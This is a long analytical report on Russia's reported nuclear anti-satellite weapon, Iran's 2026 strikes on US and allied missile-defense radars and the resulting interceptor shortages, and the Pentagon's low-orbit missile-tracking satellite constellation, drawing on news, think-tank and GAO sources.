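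US officials link the project to Kosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022, shortly before it invaded Ukraine. Russia says the satellite tests equipment under radiation. Its unusual orbit, about 2,000 kilometers up, has stronger radiation than most low orbits. In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department official, said the radiation there was still too weak for the kind of testing Russia described. Her statement casts doubt on Russia's explanation but is not evidence of a weapon, and US officials have not said that Kosmos 2553 carries a warhead. Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the satellite may have failed in late 2024.

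Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's October 2026 report. The weapon could cause "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites", in the report's words as quoted by Karabashian. EconoTimes' *DIA Reports U.S. and Iran Took Offensive Space Actions* (2026) gives July 2026 as the cutoff for the report's information. Peter Garretson, a fellow at the American Foreign Policy Council, considers the direct acknowledgment of this weapon the main change from the agency's earlier reports on space, according to BlackSeaNews' *Розвідка США викрила РФ у розробці супутника для ядерної зброї*, a Ukrainian summary of the American coverage.

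In November 2026 German news organizations reported a much more specific warning from Western intelligence agencies, which said early that month that Russia could launch a satellite called Sputnik-S within 60 days. The agencies believed the satellite had been ready near Moscow for several years, and the German military's Space Command thought it could reach orbit as early as December. The Russian embassy in Germany dismissed such accusations as propaganda, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the reports were "hardly worth taking seriously".

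Accounts of the warning differ on whether the satellite already carries a nuclear warhead. In Meduza's account it does, but Bloomberg, as quoted in Political Wire's *Allies Warn Russia May Launch Nuclear Space Weapon* (2026), describes a satellite *designed* to carry one. A satellite without a warhead could be a test, a bluff or a weapon that Russia means to arm later, and observers on the ground might be unable to tell which.

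Outsiders can check that Kosmos 2553 exists and where it orbits, but the claims about a warhead depend on unpublished government intelligence. Two American administrations with very different policies toward Russia have made the accusation, which makes it less likely that one of them invented it for political reasons. Agreement from allied governments is weaker evidence, since they may be relying on the same American intelligence. Even General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, was cautious in April 2026, when he said that the Russians were "thinking about placing in orbit" such a weapon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026). Russia probably has a program to develop this weapon, but it is much less certain that an armed satellite is ready or that Russia has decided to launch one.

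### How much damage it would do

Public estimates of the damage vary widely. The Associated Press (2025) reported that security officials expected the weapon to disable virtually every satellite in low orbit at once. Meduza cites experts who expect a third of them to fail within hours or days, and more to fail later. More than 12,000 satellites were working in August 2025, most of them in low orbit, so a third would be roughly 4,000, which is consistent with the Defense Intelligence Agency's "thousands".

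Starfish Prime makes the claim of "virtually every satellite at once" hard to believe. Prompt radiation from one explosion reaches only the satellites in its line of sight, and the trapped electrons take weeks or months to damage satellites. The estimate of a third is more plausible, but it is also the figure usually given for 1962, when satellites were few and nobody had built them to survive a nuclear explosion. Modern satellites vary greatly in how much radiation they can tolerate.

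BlackSeaNews reports an even broader warning from American intelligence that an explosion could be designed to affect low orbits, the middle orbits that navigation satellites use, and geostationary orbit. The claim about geostationary orbit matters most for missile warning. An explosion in low orbit would be unlikely to do much harm there because of the distance.

### What defenders can do

ISS Tracker's *U.S. vulnerable to Russian escalation in space, new report warns* lists remedies recommended by one group of analysts, including many satellites in varied orbits, hardening against radiation, and the ability to replace losses quickly. Varied orbits help because some satellites would be far from the explosion. Quick replacement is of limited use on its own, because new satellites would have to fly through the same kind of electron belt that crippled Telstar. They would need hardening too,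 which adds weight and cost to each one. Researchers have studied using low-frequency radio waves to drain the electrons from the belt, but no one has shown that this works on the necessary scale.

The German military's cyber and information command told journalists that protecting its systems would be enormously expensive, and one of its representatives suggested developing ways to neutralize hostile satellites instead. But according to Meduza, US intelligence believes the Russian weapon would be virtually impossible to counter effectively once it was in orbit. Attacking it would also be risky, since Russia might set it off first. A war-gaming study described in Livingstone (2026), *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says*, found that the United States has no tested response to a nuclear explosion in space.

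The best technical remedy for radar blackout is to use more high-frequency radars and place them so that some can see around the cloud. That would help with tracking, but it would not stop the infrared glow from hiding warheads from kill vehicles.

### Who has reason to hold back

A country that sets off a nuclear weapon in low orbit damages its own satellites along with everyone else's. John Plumb, then the Pentagon's head of space policy, called the Russian weapon "indiscriminate" in 2024. The risk to its own satellites gives Russia a reason not to use the weapon, though a weaker one than the United States would have, because Western forces depend more on satellites. Russia would also damage the satellites of China, its most important partner. Russia would have the least reason to hold back if it were losing a war and thought it had little left to protect. Pentagon officials told Air &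 Space Forces Magazine that Russia wants the weapon because its conventional forces are weaker than NATO's, which suggests that the officials have this situation in mind.

Russia could also benefit without setting the weapon off, because the threat alone might discourage the United States from intervening in a crisis. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, called the weapon's possible deployment "Day Zero", because from then on no one could count on having satellites the next day.

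China has much more to lose from a nuclear explosion in low orbit than it once did. Karabashian reports that China uses low orbit heavily and has more than 510 intelligence and surveillance satellites, three times as many as in 2018. North Korea has a single military reconnaissance satellite in low orbit, so it would lose very little, and it already has nuclear warheads and long-range missiles.

An attacker that had already decided on a nuclear strike against the United States would be risking its own destruction, so the prospect of losing a few hundred satellites would hardly deter it. Concern for satellites can discourage a country from using a nuclear weapon in space outside a wider nuclear attack, to win a conventional war or intimidate an opponent. It offers much less protection against radar blackout during a missile attack, which is the case that matters most for missile defense.

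The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has a similar gap. It forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit, so Russia would violate it by launching an armed satellite. But it does not forbid building such a satellite and keeping it on the ground, or orbiting one without a warhead. It also does not provide for inspections before launch, so Russia could deny that a satellite was armed. A country can withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice. The treaty still makes deployment more politically damaging for Russia, especially among countries whose satellites would be at risk.

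A missile that carries a warhead into space and explodes there never enters orbit, so the 1967 treaty does not cover it. The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibits such explosions, but neither China nor North Korea has signed it.

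## Iran's attacks on missile-defense radars and interceptor stocks, 2024 to 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and that same day Iran began attacking the radars that US and allied missile defenses depend on. It used only drones and conventional missiles, not lasers or nuclear weapons. The fighting stopped with a ceasefire after 39 days but resumed in July. Iran also forced the defenders to use a large share of their interceptors, and analysts can estimate that loss much better than the damage to the radars.

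### Which radars Iran hit

The strongest evidence of damage is for an AN/TPY-2, the main radar of the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. A US official confirmed that Iran had destroyed it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in ARY News' *Iran destroys $300M US missile defence radar in Jordan* (2026). A Jordanian source said only that the radar was damaged, according to ABC News' *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (2026). Satellite pictures from March 2 already showed damage to the buildings that house it, but the published accounts give no exact date for the strike. A photograph on social media seemed to show the wreck, but TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* treated the photograph as unverified because AI fakes have become so good.

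Iran also damaged the AN/FPS-132, a large fixed early-warning radar in Qatar. TWZ dates the strike to the first day of the war. A satellite image from March 3 showed debris from one of the radar's three faces and water from firefighting. In April, Al Jazeera published photographs of burnt components and wiring. The Aviationist (2026) cautioned that the photographs did not show whether the radar still worked or how long repairs would take. It also noted that Qatar owns the radar, though many reports had called it American.

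The evidence from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia is weaker. Satellite pictures showed hits on two Emirati sites with buildings for AN/TPY-2 radars, and a charred tent near Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia that had once sheltered another. But crews can tow these radars away, so a burnt shelter does not prove that a radar was destroyed. ABC News could not determine whether the Saudi shelter held a radar when Iran struck. The same article is less careful about the UAE. It describes two radars there as "visibly damaged" on the first day, but its pictures are from March 1, and elsewhere it says only that the sites were hit. A CNN story carried by KEYT lists the Emirati buildings among equipment "apparently destroyed".

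Some early reports of radar strikes were probably wrong. A video from February 28 shows a drone hitting a large dome at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. Later satellite images suggested that the dome covered a satellite communications terminal, though many people had taken it for a missile-defense radar, which can sit under the same kind of dome.

The totals also differ, with ABC News counting at least ten radar sites struck by March 18 and *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) counting seven US military sites with damage to radars and communications equipment. Neither figure is a count of destroyed radars. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed another THAAD radar in Jordan (Al Bawaba, *Iran destroys U.S. C-RAM radar, THAAD, Patriot system in Jordan*, 2026), but no one else seems to have confirmed this.

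An official damage assessment would settle much of this, but the Pentagon told ABC News that it does not discuss such assessments. In May, the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the Pentagon had published no comprehensive account of its combat losses. The service's own list, compiled from news reports and official statements, covers only aircraft. The Pentagon's cost estimate at the time, $29 billion, excluded damage to bases, according to Korte (2026). An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June would require an assessment that includes radar arrays. No official account of the radar losses seems to have appeared since.

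Early in the war, the satellite company Planet Labs began delaying the release of its pictures of the region by 14 days, and its competitor Vantor does not share pictures of US military sites. The public record is therefore best for the first week of the war.

### What the radars did for the interceptors

The Qatari radar can detect ballistic missiles up to 5,000 kilometers away in every direction. It triggers the alarm and directs other sensors to the missiles. Its main contribution is warning time, which is very short in the Gulf. Cicurel puts the flight time of a missile from Iran at three to ten minutes to Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar or the UAE, compared with 12 to 15 minutes to Israel.

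The AN/TPY-2 radar tracks a missile precisely enough to direct an interceptor at it. According to *Last Rounds?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, a THAAD battery has one radar and six launchers with eight interceptors each. An attacker who destroys the radar can leave 48 interceptors without targeting data. Tom Karako, who directs missile-defense research at CSIS, told ABC News that losing the radar "disables the whole THAAD battery". William Alberque, a former NATO arms-control official who was describing the whole network rather than one battery, thought that losing one radar would leave the region only "partially blinded", because the defenders can combine data from other radars.

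THAAD intercepts missiles at higher altitudes and longer ranges than Patriot, the other main American system on land. NDTV's *US THAAD Radar System, Worth $300 Million, Obliterated By Iran* reported that the loss of the Jordanian radar shifted more of the interception work to Patriot. Patriot interceptors were already scarce, and a defense without its upper layer has fewer chances to hit each missile.

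Cicurel also writes that when detection comes late or tracking is poor, a crew has to fire more interceptors at each missile, or misses it. Blinding a radar can therefore use up interceptors faster, even if the defense still stops most of what the enemy fires.

### How cheap drones reached them

A ballistic missile at an altitude of 100 kilometers is above a radar's horizon from more than 1,000 kilometers away, but the curve of the Earth hides a drone flying close to the ground until it is within a few tens of kilometers. Cicurel thinks Iran probably reached several of the sites with low-flying drones, because sensors built to watch high altitudes cannot reliably detect them.

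The radars are also easy to find and hard to protect. The one in Qatar cannot move, and the AN/TPY-2 travels on trailers but takes time to pack up and move. A radar must send and receive radio waves, so engineers cannot put it behind concrete, and minor damage to its face can disable it for a long time. Karako said that American planners expected Iran to send drones against the radars, and TWZ had warned about the danger since at least 2019. A missile-defense radar needs short-range weapons nearby to defend it against drones. Taiwan has placed a rapid-fire gun beside its large warning radar, but TWZ considers that an exception.

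The difference in price is enormous.

| Item | Approximate price | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian attack drone | $20,000 to $50,000 | Iran fired about 3,770 in the first weeks |
| Patriot interceptor | $4 million | About 650 a year, half of them for the US |
| THAAD interceptor | $15 million | 96 a year |
| AN/TPY-2 radar | $250 million to $1 billion | About 16 built for all countries; years to replace |
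| AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar | $1.1 billion in 2013, including support | Years to replace |

The drone and Patriot prices come from Tugendhat's *The Economics of Victory in Ukraine and Defeat in Iran*. The THAAD price is based on a Small Wars Journal estimate that 198 interceptors cost $3 billion. Sources disagree most about the price of the AN/TPY-2 radar. TWZ gives $250 million to $300 million, and ABC News gives about $500 million. The Wall Street Journal, as cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Strike worth a billion* (2026), gives $500 million to $1 billion for a new one.

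Comparing the cost of one drone with the cost of one radar exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because the defenders shot down most of the drones. But all 3,770 drones together would have cost Iran about $75 million to $190 million, less than the lowest price for a single AN/TPY-2 radar.

Scarcity, more than money, is the main obstacle to replacing the radars. CSIS counts only 13 AN/TPY-2s ever delivered to the United States, and Cozmei (2026), in *Un atac surpriză al Iranului a distrus un radar*, gives 13 or 14. The quickest way to replace one is to move a radar already deployed elsewhere. The Pentagon rushed to replace the radar in Jordan, and CSIS reports that it may have taken THAAD parts from South Korea.

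Tugendhat also criticizes the United States for firing $4 million Patriot interceptors at cheap drones. But CSIS says American forces rarely did this and mostly used guns and air-to-air missiles, though Gulf states may have fired Patriots at drones early in the war. Some of the air-to-air missiles cost $1 million each, so the cost exchange still favored Iran.

### The attacks of 2024 and what counts as an interception

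Iran attacked Israel in April 2024 with more than 200 drones and 110 to 130 ballistic missiles. Israel's military announced that it had stopped 99% of them. *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) calculates a lower rate of 80 to 87% for the ballistic missiles. US officials said that about half of these had failed on their own, which leaves 50 to 70 that threatened Israel, and nine or ten of those hit the ground. The 99% figure is higher because it also counts the missiles that failed on their own and the slow drones, essentially all of which aircraft shot down.

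In October 2024 Iran fired 181 ballistic missiles and no drones. Fetter and Wright estimate that about 165 launched successfully. At least 32 hit Nevatim air base, but the defenders may have let many of these through to save interceptors for populated areas. Fetter and Wright therefore looked only at the area around Tel Aviv, where they found at least nine or ten impacts from 50 to 65 missiles. This implies an interception rate of no more than 80 to 86%.

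The American Physical Society panel estimated that 60 to 80% of the medium-range missiles in one of the 2024 attacks were intercepted. Different ways of counting could account for much of the gap between this estimate and Fetter and Wright's. If the hits on Nevatim count as failures, about a quarter of October's 165 missiles got through, so the interception rate was about 75%. Fetter and Wright's figure is a better measure of how well the interceptors work, while the panel's lower figure is a better guide to how many missiles an attacker can expect to land.

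Analysts also disagree about how often a single interceptor succeeds. *How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the "12-Day War"?* infers from the 2024 attacks that one Israeli Arrow interceptor succeeds 80 to 90% of the time, and that two would succeed more than 96% of the time. Fetter and Wright treat 80 to 85% as the success rate of the whole defense, which means that each interceptor worked only 55 to 60% of the time if Israel fired two at each missile. The number it fired is secret, but if it usually fired two, the higher estimate can't be right, because only two or three missiles should have got through in April 2024, and nine or ten did.

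### Larger attacks in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel over 12 days. The United States alone used more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 ship-launched Standard Missile-3s, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) judged that Israel's missile defense succeeded but was badly strained.

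The 2026 war was much bigger. By Cicurel's count, Iran had fired roughly 5,400 weapons at more than a dozen countries by late March. About 3,770 were drones, about 1,560 were ballistic missiles and 28 were cruise missiles. Eight Arab states together reported about 4,900 attacks in the first four weeks, and Armstrong (2026) notes that only a fifth of these were missiles. Cicurel reports that the defenders intercepted over 90% of the missiles and drones, and that drones scored more than twice as many hits as missiles.

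Iran seldom saturated the defense of any one country, partly because it spread its fire so widely and partly because American and Israeli forces struck its launchers. Cicurel reports that Iran fired more than 430 ballistic missiles on the first day and fewer than 30 a day in the second week. CSIS also reports a fall of about 90%, but it counts "500 ballistic missiles" or more over the first four days, which fits Cicurel's figure only if Iran fired very few on days two to four.

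The heavy early fire may also have led defenders to misidentify aircraft. On March 1, while Iranian missiles and drones were arriving, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters.

There is reason for some caution about the 90% figure. Cicurel works for JINSA, a Washington institute that had campaigned for Israel to join the regional command whose defenses the report praises. The governments that supply the data also have an interest in looking well defended. In addition, an interception does not always prevent damage. More than half of the missiles fired at Israel carried cluster munitions, which can scatter over a wide area even when an interceptor hits the missile.

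Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who also disputed the US Army's claims for Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, puts its success rate far lower. His preliminary estimate is that Patriot may have stopped fewer than 5% of Iran's ballistic missiles, according to *Перехватить нельзя потратить* (2026), the Russian tabloid Life.ru's account of a column by the military analyst Winslow Wheeler. This is hard to believe without more evidence. In the first weeks, Iran fired roughly 1,000 ballistic missiles at the Gulf states, which relied heavily on Patriot for defense. If Patriot had almost always failed, hundreds of warheads should have landed, unless other systems stopped them or the missiles broke down. Secrecy could hide some of those impacts, but probably not most. Patriot's true success rate could still be well below 90%.

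When the war resumed in July, Iran sent drones and advanced ballistic missiles together. In *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026), an anonymous US official said that this combination had overwhelmed American defenses and that Iran had attacked at least nine US outposts since July 9. Attacks on July 17 and 18 killed three American soldiers, reportedly at the Jordanian base where Iran had destroyed the THAAD radar in March.

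### Interceptors fired and interceptors made

US forces fired 198 THAAD interceptors in the first 16 days of the war, according to a Payne Institute estimate reported in Small Wars Journal. Lockheed Martin makes about 96 a year, so that is more than two years of production.

Estimates of the remaining stocks vary widely. In late July, CSIS estimated that the United States had 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452 before the war, and 759 to 827 Patriots, about a third of the prewar number (Stars and Stripes, 2026). A week later, Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) relayed a CNN report that nearly 80% of the THAAD interceptors and half of the Patriots were gone. Patriots were the more depleted stock according to CSIS, but THAAD interceptors were according to CNN. CSIS may have overestimated the remaining THAAD stock. A Washington Post story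 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites officials who said the United States had fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors in defense of Israel alone. If so, the drop of 174 to 218 in the CSIS figures leaves almost none for the defense of the Gulf, though new deliveries might explain part of the difference. The Pentagon has not confirmed any of these estimates.

Because of the shortage, American forces now let some missiles through when they judge that no American lives are at risk, according to Turse's source. CSIS warned that they might also fire fewer interceptors at each target. The Pentagon denies that its capabilities have diminished, according to OPB's *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack* (2026), but in August an official described key stocks as "extremely low" in ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026).

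Large attacks still use up many interceptors. In September US forces fired up to 70 Patriot and more than a dozen THAAD interceptors against a single Iranian attack in Jordan, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed in Sputnik's *US Military Fires Around 80 Scarce Missiles to Repel Single Iranian Strike* (2026). At current rates, the American share of production would take about two and a half months to replace 70 Patriots.

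Lockheed Martin plans to raise output to 400 THAAD interceptors and 2,000 Patriots a year, and in late July the Army awarded it a contract worth up to $58.6 billion (Army Times, 2026). The missiles will take years to arrive after they are ordered. In May, before the fighting resumed, Park expected in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that both stocks would need three years or more to return to prewar levels.

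### Did losing the radars let more missiles through?

The UAE's figures come closest to an answer. At first, it published how many missiles and drones arrived and how many it stopped. About 5% got through up to March 9, and 25% got through on March 10, after which the UAE stopped publishing complete data.

This is weak evidence that radar losses mattered. Iran hit the Emirati radar sites at the start of the war, but the leak rate stayed low for more than a week. If the radar losses had caused the leaks, the rate should have risen within a day or two. A shortage of interceptors, a different mix of weapons or one bad day could explain the jump just as well. The decision to stop publishing suggests that the UAE disliked what the numbers showed.

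Responsible Statecraft's *Iran wipes out US-Israeli radars & sensors, changing course of war* argues that the radars mattered a great deal, citing hits in late March on Tel Aviv and the towns of Dimona and Arad. The article infers that the defenders failed to detect the missiles, because Israel would surely have spent scarce interceptors to protect Dimona, which is near important nuclear facilities. But Cicurel reports that Israeli defenses tried several times to intercept the two missiles that hit Dimona and Arad, so they had evidently detected the missiles. The interceptors might have missed because of poor tracking or ordinary failure. The article also treats ten damaged sites as ten lost radars.

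In July, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* still described interception rates as high, though not perfect. Harding's *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (2026) reports an intelligence assessment that Saudi Arabia stopped 252 of 278 Houthi attacks (91%) over five months. The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, have fewer weapons than Iran.

Other sensors probably made up for much of the loss. The defenders still had other land radars, and US warships carry radars too, although Park notes that the ships were mostly too far from the Gulf to intercept missiles. The sharp fall in Iranian launches could also have hidden a decline in the defenses, because a damaged defense may be able to cope with 30 missiles a day but not 430.

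The best measure of the damage would be how many interceptors the defenders fired at each missile before and after they lost the radars, but nobody has published those figures. If poor tracking made crews fire three interceptors at a missile instead of two, the interception rate might hardly change while the stock shrank 50% faster. The public evidence does not show that the radar losses lowered interception rates, but they quite possibly increased the number of interceptors used for each interception.

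### What carries over to satellites and nuclear attack

The radars in Jordan and Qatar were vulnerable because they were few, expensive, slow to replace and easy to locate. Large warning satellites have the same weaknesses, and anyone who tracks one can predict its orbit. Drones, the cheapest means of attack in this war, cannot reach satellites, but they can threaten the equipment on the ground. Iran hit satellite dishes in Qatar and communications terminals in Bahrain, and a satellite's warning is useless if it cannot reach the crews who need it. Moving missile tracking into orbit, which TWZ recommends after these losses, would still leave it dependent on ground equipment that Iran can attack.

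The interception rates are a very poor guide to how well defenses would stop a nuclear attack on the United States. Fetter and Wright note that Israel was defending a populated area the size of Delaware against medium-range missiles that carried no decoys or other countermeasures. Long-range nuclear missiles would probably carry countermeasures, and stopping them takes different interceptors.

Even the same interception rate would mean something very different against nuclear warheads. The 32 or more missiles that hit Nevatim in October 2024 did not close the base, and Israelis filed only about $50 million in damage claims for the whole attack. If ten nuclear warheads arrived and the defense had an 85% chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest, it would have about a 20% chance of stopping all ten (0.85 to the tenth power). To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, it would need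 to stop each one about 99% of the time. It also could not save interceptors by letting a few missiles through, as American forces did in July.

The attacks on radars are a much better guide to threats elsewhere. The two AN/TPY-2s in Japan, which would help track a North Korean missile early in its flight, are the same model as the one Iran destroyed in Jordan. Distance protects radars in Alaska or Greenland from drones launched in an enemy's own territory, but not from drones launched nearby. Ukraine showed in 2025 that a nearby launch is possible by smuggling drones into Russia and attacking air bases there.

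Losing a radar that also watches for nuclear missiles leaves a country with one less way to check whether an apparent nuclear attack is real, and only minutes to do it, as TWZ notes. In 2024 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir.

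## The US missile-tracking constellation and the case for many small satellites

For more than fifty years, American missile warning from space has depended on a few large satellites in high orbits, which, like the radars that Iran damaged, are hard to replace. The Pentagon is now adding hundreds of small satellites in low orbit, so that an enemy would have to destroy many to do much harm. That reasoning is fairly sound for weapons that attack one satellite at a time, but weaker for a fault, a hack or a nuclear explosion that affects them all. As of December 2026, the United States still appears to have no operational missile-tracking satellites in the new constellation, only prototypes and the satellites that will relay the tracking data.

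### From ten satellites to several hundred

The Space Development Agency runs the program. The Pentagon set up the agency in 2019, and it is now part of the Space Force. The program's Tracking Layer uses infrared sensors to look for missiles, and its Transport Layer passes data between satellites and down to the ground. The table uses figures from *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress.

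| System | Orbit | First launch | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program | Geostationary | 1970 | More than 20 |
| Space Based Infrared System | Geostationary and highly elliptical | 2011 | 10, including sensors on other satellites |
| Next Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Geostationary and highly elliptical | Planned for 2026 | 4 |
| Medium-orbit warning and tracking | Medium | Planned for 2026 | 24 to 36 |
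| Tracking and Transport Layers | Low | 2025 | 616 in the first three operational batches |

Elsewhere GAO gives the plan for low orbit as at least 300 to 500 satellites, so the final number is uncertain.

The Pentagon wants low satellites partly because the few high ones are attractive targets. It also worries about hypersonic gliders, which Russia and China have tested. These can change course and glow much less brightly than a burning rocket engine. Brightness falls with the square of the distance, so a satellite's mirror 1,000 kilometers from a glider collects about 1,300 times as much of its light as the same mirror would from 36,000 kilometers away.

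A low satellite sees a smaller area than a high one. It can watch a given piece of ground for only about ten minutes, and the ground sweeps past so quickly that software has more trouble separating a missile from the background. It is also much more vulnerable to lasers on the ground. Each satellite lasts about five years, so the agency would have to launch 60 to 100 a year indefinitely to keep 300 to 500 in orbit. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $35 billion on the program through fiscal 2029.

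Some of the tracking satellites will have a wide field of view and search for launches on their own. Others will see a smaller area more precisely and will need a cue about where to look. The Missile Defense Agency has also developed the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS), which follows objects too dim for the older warning satellites.

Telling a warhead from a decoy is a separate problem, and the Missile Defense Agency plans a "discriminating space sensor" to address it. *Missile Defense Agency eyes discriminating space sensor launch by 2029* (Albon, 2024) reports that the idea had passed its ground tests and that the agency's director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, expected to launch a prototype by 2029. Collins said the agency believed it could make this distinction from space, but no public test in orbit has yet shown that it can.

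### How two satellites locate a missile

An infrared telescope measures the direction of a hot object but not its distance, so one satellite can only narrow a missile's position to a straight line. A second satellite observing from elsewhere at the same moment provides another line, and the missile is where the two meet. Repeated measurements then give its speed and course in three dimensions.

The lines never quite meet, because each measurement is slightly off, so the computer picks the point that best fits both. The accuracy of that point depends on the angle between the lines. Suppose each satellite is 2,000 kilometers from the missile and measures its direction to within 0.003 degrees, which puts each line off by about 100 meters. The error in the worst direction is then 100 meters / √(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the lines.

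| Angle between the two lines of sight | Error in the worst direction |
|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 100 meters |
| 30 degrees | 270 meters |
| 10 degrees | 810 meters |

Two satellites close together are therefore not much better than one at locating a missile. Their clocks also have to be synchronized. A long-range missile travels at about seven kilometers per second, so if the clocks differ by a tenth of a second, the satellites see the missile at points 700 meters apart.

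When several missiles fly close together, the computer must match each dot in one satellite's picture to the right dot in the other's, and a wrong match can make it report a missile that doesn't exist. A third satellite helps because the false point where two mismatched lines of sight cross seldom lies on the third satellite's line of sight to a missile.

One satellite is often enough to track an ordinary ballistic missile, because analysts know how familiar models accelerate and gravity determines the path once the engines stop. They can't make the same assumptions about a glider that turns.

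According to GAO, each satellite's onboard processor searches the raw images for possible missiles and forms only a two-dimensional track, which records an object's position, motion through the field of view and brightness. The satellite then sends the track to a ground processing facility. A three-dimensional track therefore depends on the data links as much as on the sensors.

### What was in orbit by December 2026

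The tracking satellites launched so far seem to be prototypes. According to Albon's *Pentagon launches six satellites to boost missile tracking capability* (2024), six went up in February 2024, two of them carrying HBTSS. According to Albon's *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test* (2024), the agency's demonstration satellites were collecting data in April but had not yet been in the right place during a missile launch. The HBTSS pair tracked its first hypersonic test vehicle that June, and Collins said it could also detect missiles whenever it passed over Ukraine or Israel. The sensor evidently works, but two satellites that pass over a place only occasionally cannot watch it continuously, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published how accurate the tracks were.

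The Space Development Agency's first operational batch, Tranche 1, is to have 126 relay satellites and 28 tracking satellites (C4ISRNet, *Space Development Agency delays next launch amid supply chain woes*, 2025). Supply problems helped push its first launch from September 2024 to September 2025 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation*, 2026). The agency launched 21 relay satellites that month and 21 more in October. It had planned to keep launching monthly, but a problem with software readiness delayed the third launch into 2026 (Machi, *Software Readiness Issue Pushes Next SDA Launch To 2026*, 2025). The agency's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, then announced a "strategic pause" to fix faults in the 42 satellites in orbit (Breaking Defense, *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use*, 2026).

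Launches resumed on July 16, 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following tech issues* (2026). That brought the total to 63 satellites. Another 21 relay satellites followed on October 10, as Wall reported in *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military* (2026). The total is now at least 84, or two-thirds of the number planned.

None of the 28 tracking satellites seems to have flown. An unofficial launch tracker's page, *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A*, lists the first seven for the first half of 2027. In March 2025 the agency expected an "initial warfighting capability" by early 2027, but that seems unlikely to include much missile tracking. The delay also means that the relay satellites launched in September 2025 will have spent more than a quarter of their five-year lives in orbit before they have an operational tracking satellite to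 serve, although they can carry other military data in the meantime.

The relay satellites have also had trouble with their main job, which requires laser links to pass data quickly between them. In March 2026 the agency was at least three months late demonstrating these links, and Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) still described them as unproven.

GAO had warned in January that the agency was overestimating how ready some critical technologies were. Contractors had to modify the spacecraft for the mission, which meant unplanned work and further delay. GAO also found that the agency had no schedule for the whole constellation, that the Pentagon had no reliable estimate of its lifetime cost, and that the military commands that would use it did not know when, or whether, they would get the promised capabilities.

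GAO's most serious criticism is that the agency awards contracts for a new batch every two years regardless of how the previous satellites perform. The orders fit that description. The agency ordered 72 tracking satellites for about $3.5 billion (Oxford, 2026, *SDA expands Tracking Layer satellite awards and related missile defense contracts*). In July it ordered 36 more for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). It ordered these 108 satellites, at about $49 million each, apparently before it had flown any operational tracking satellites.

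### Losing a few satellites out of many

Some Pentagon officials told GAO that a large constellation is more resilient because losing one satellite reduces its capability only slightly. For example, suppose four satellites can see a launch site at any moment and the defense needs two of them for a three-dimensional track. If an enemy disables one satellite in ten at random, the chance that fewer than two of the four still work is about 0.4%. That chance rises to 8% if three in ten are disabled and 31% if half are. If the defense instead relied on only two satellites in high orbit to watch the site, losing either would end three-dimensional tracking there.

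Orbits are predictable, so an intelligent enemy could target the satellites due over its launch site rather than choosing at random, and in this example it would need to disable only three. But the gap would move along the orbit, and the next satellites would arrive within minutes. The enemy would therefore have to attack just before the missile launch, and the attack would itself be a warning. Having many satellites makes any gap brief and hard to use, though an enemy could still open one.

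A $49 million satellite is cheap by missile-warning standards, but China and Russia do not publish the cost of the weapons that could destroy it, so it is unclear whether the defender also gains financially.

### China's weapon test of October 2026

In late October 2026 China tested a weapon in low orbit that might be able to attack such satellites. Reuters first reported the test on December 1 (*China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Three days later, relying on three anonymous sources, it reported that an SUV-sized satellite called Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile toward a missile launched from Earth (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026).

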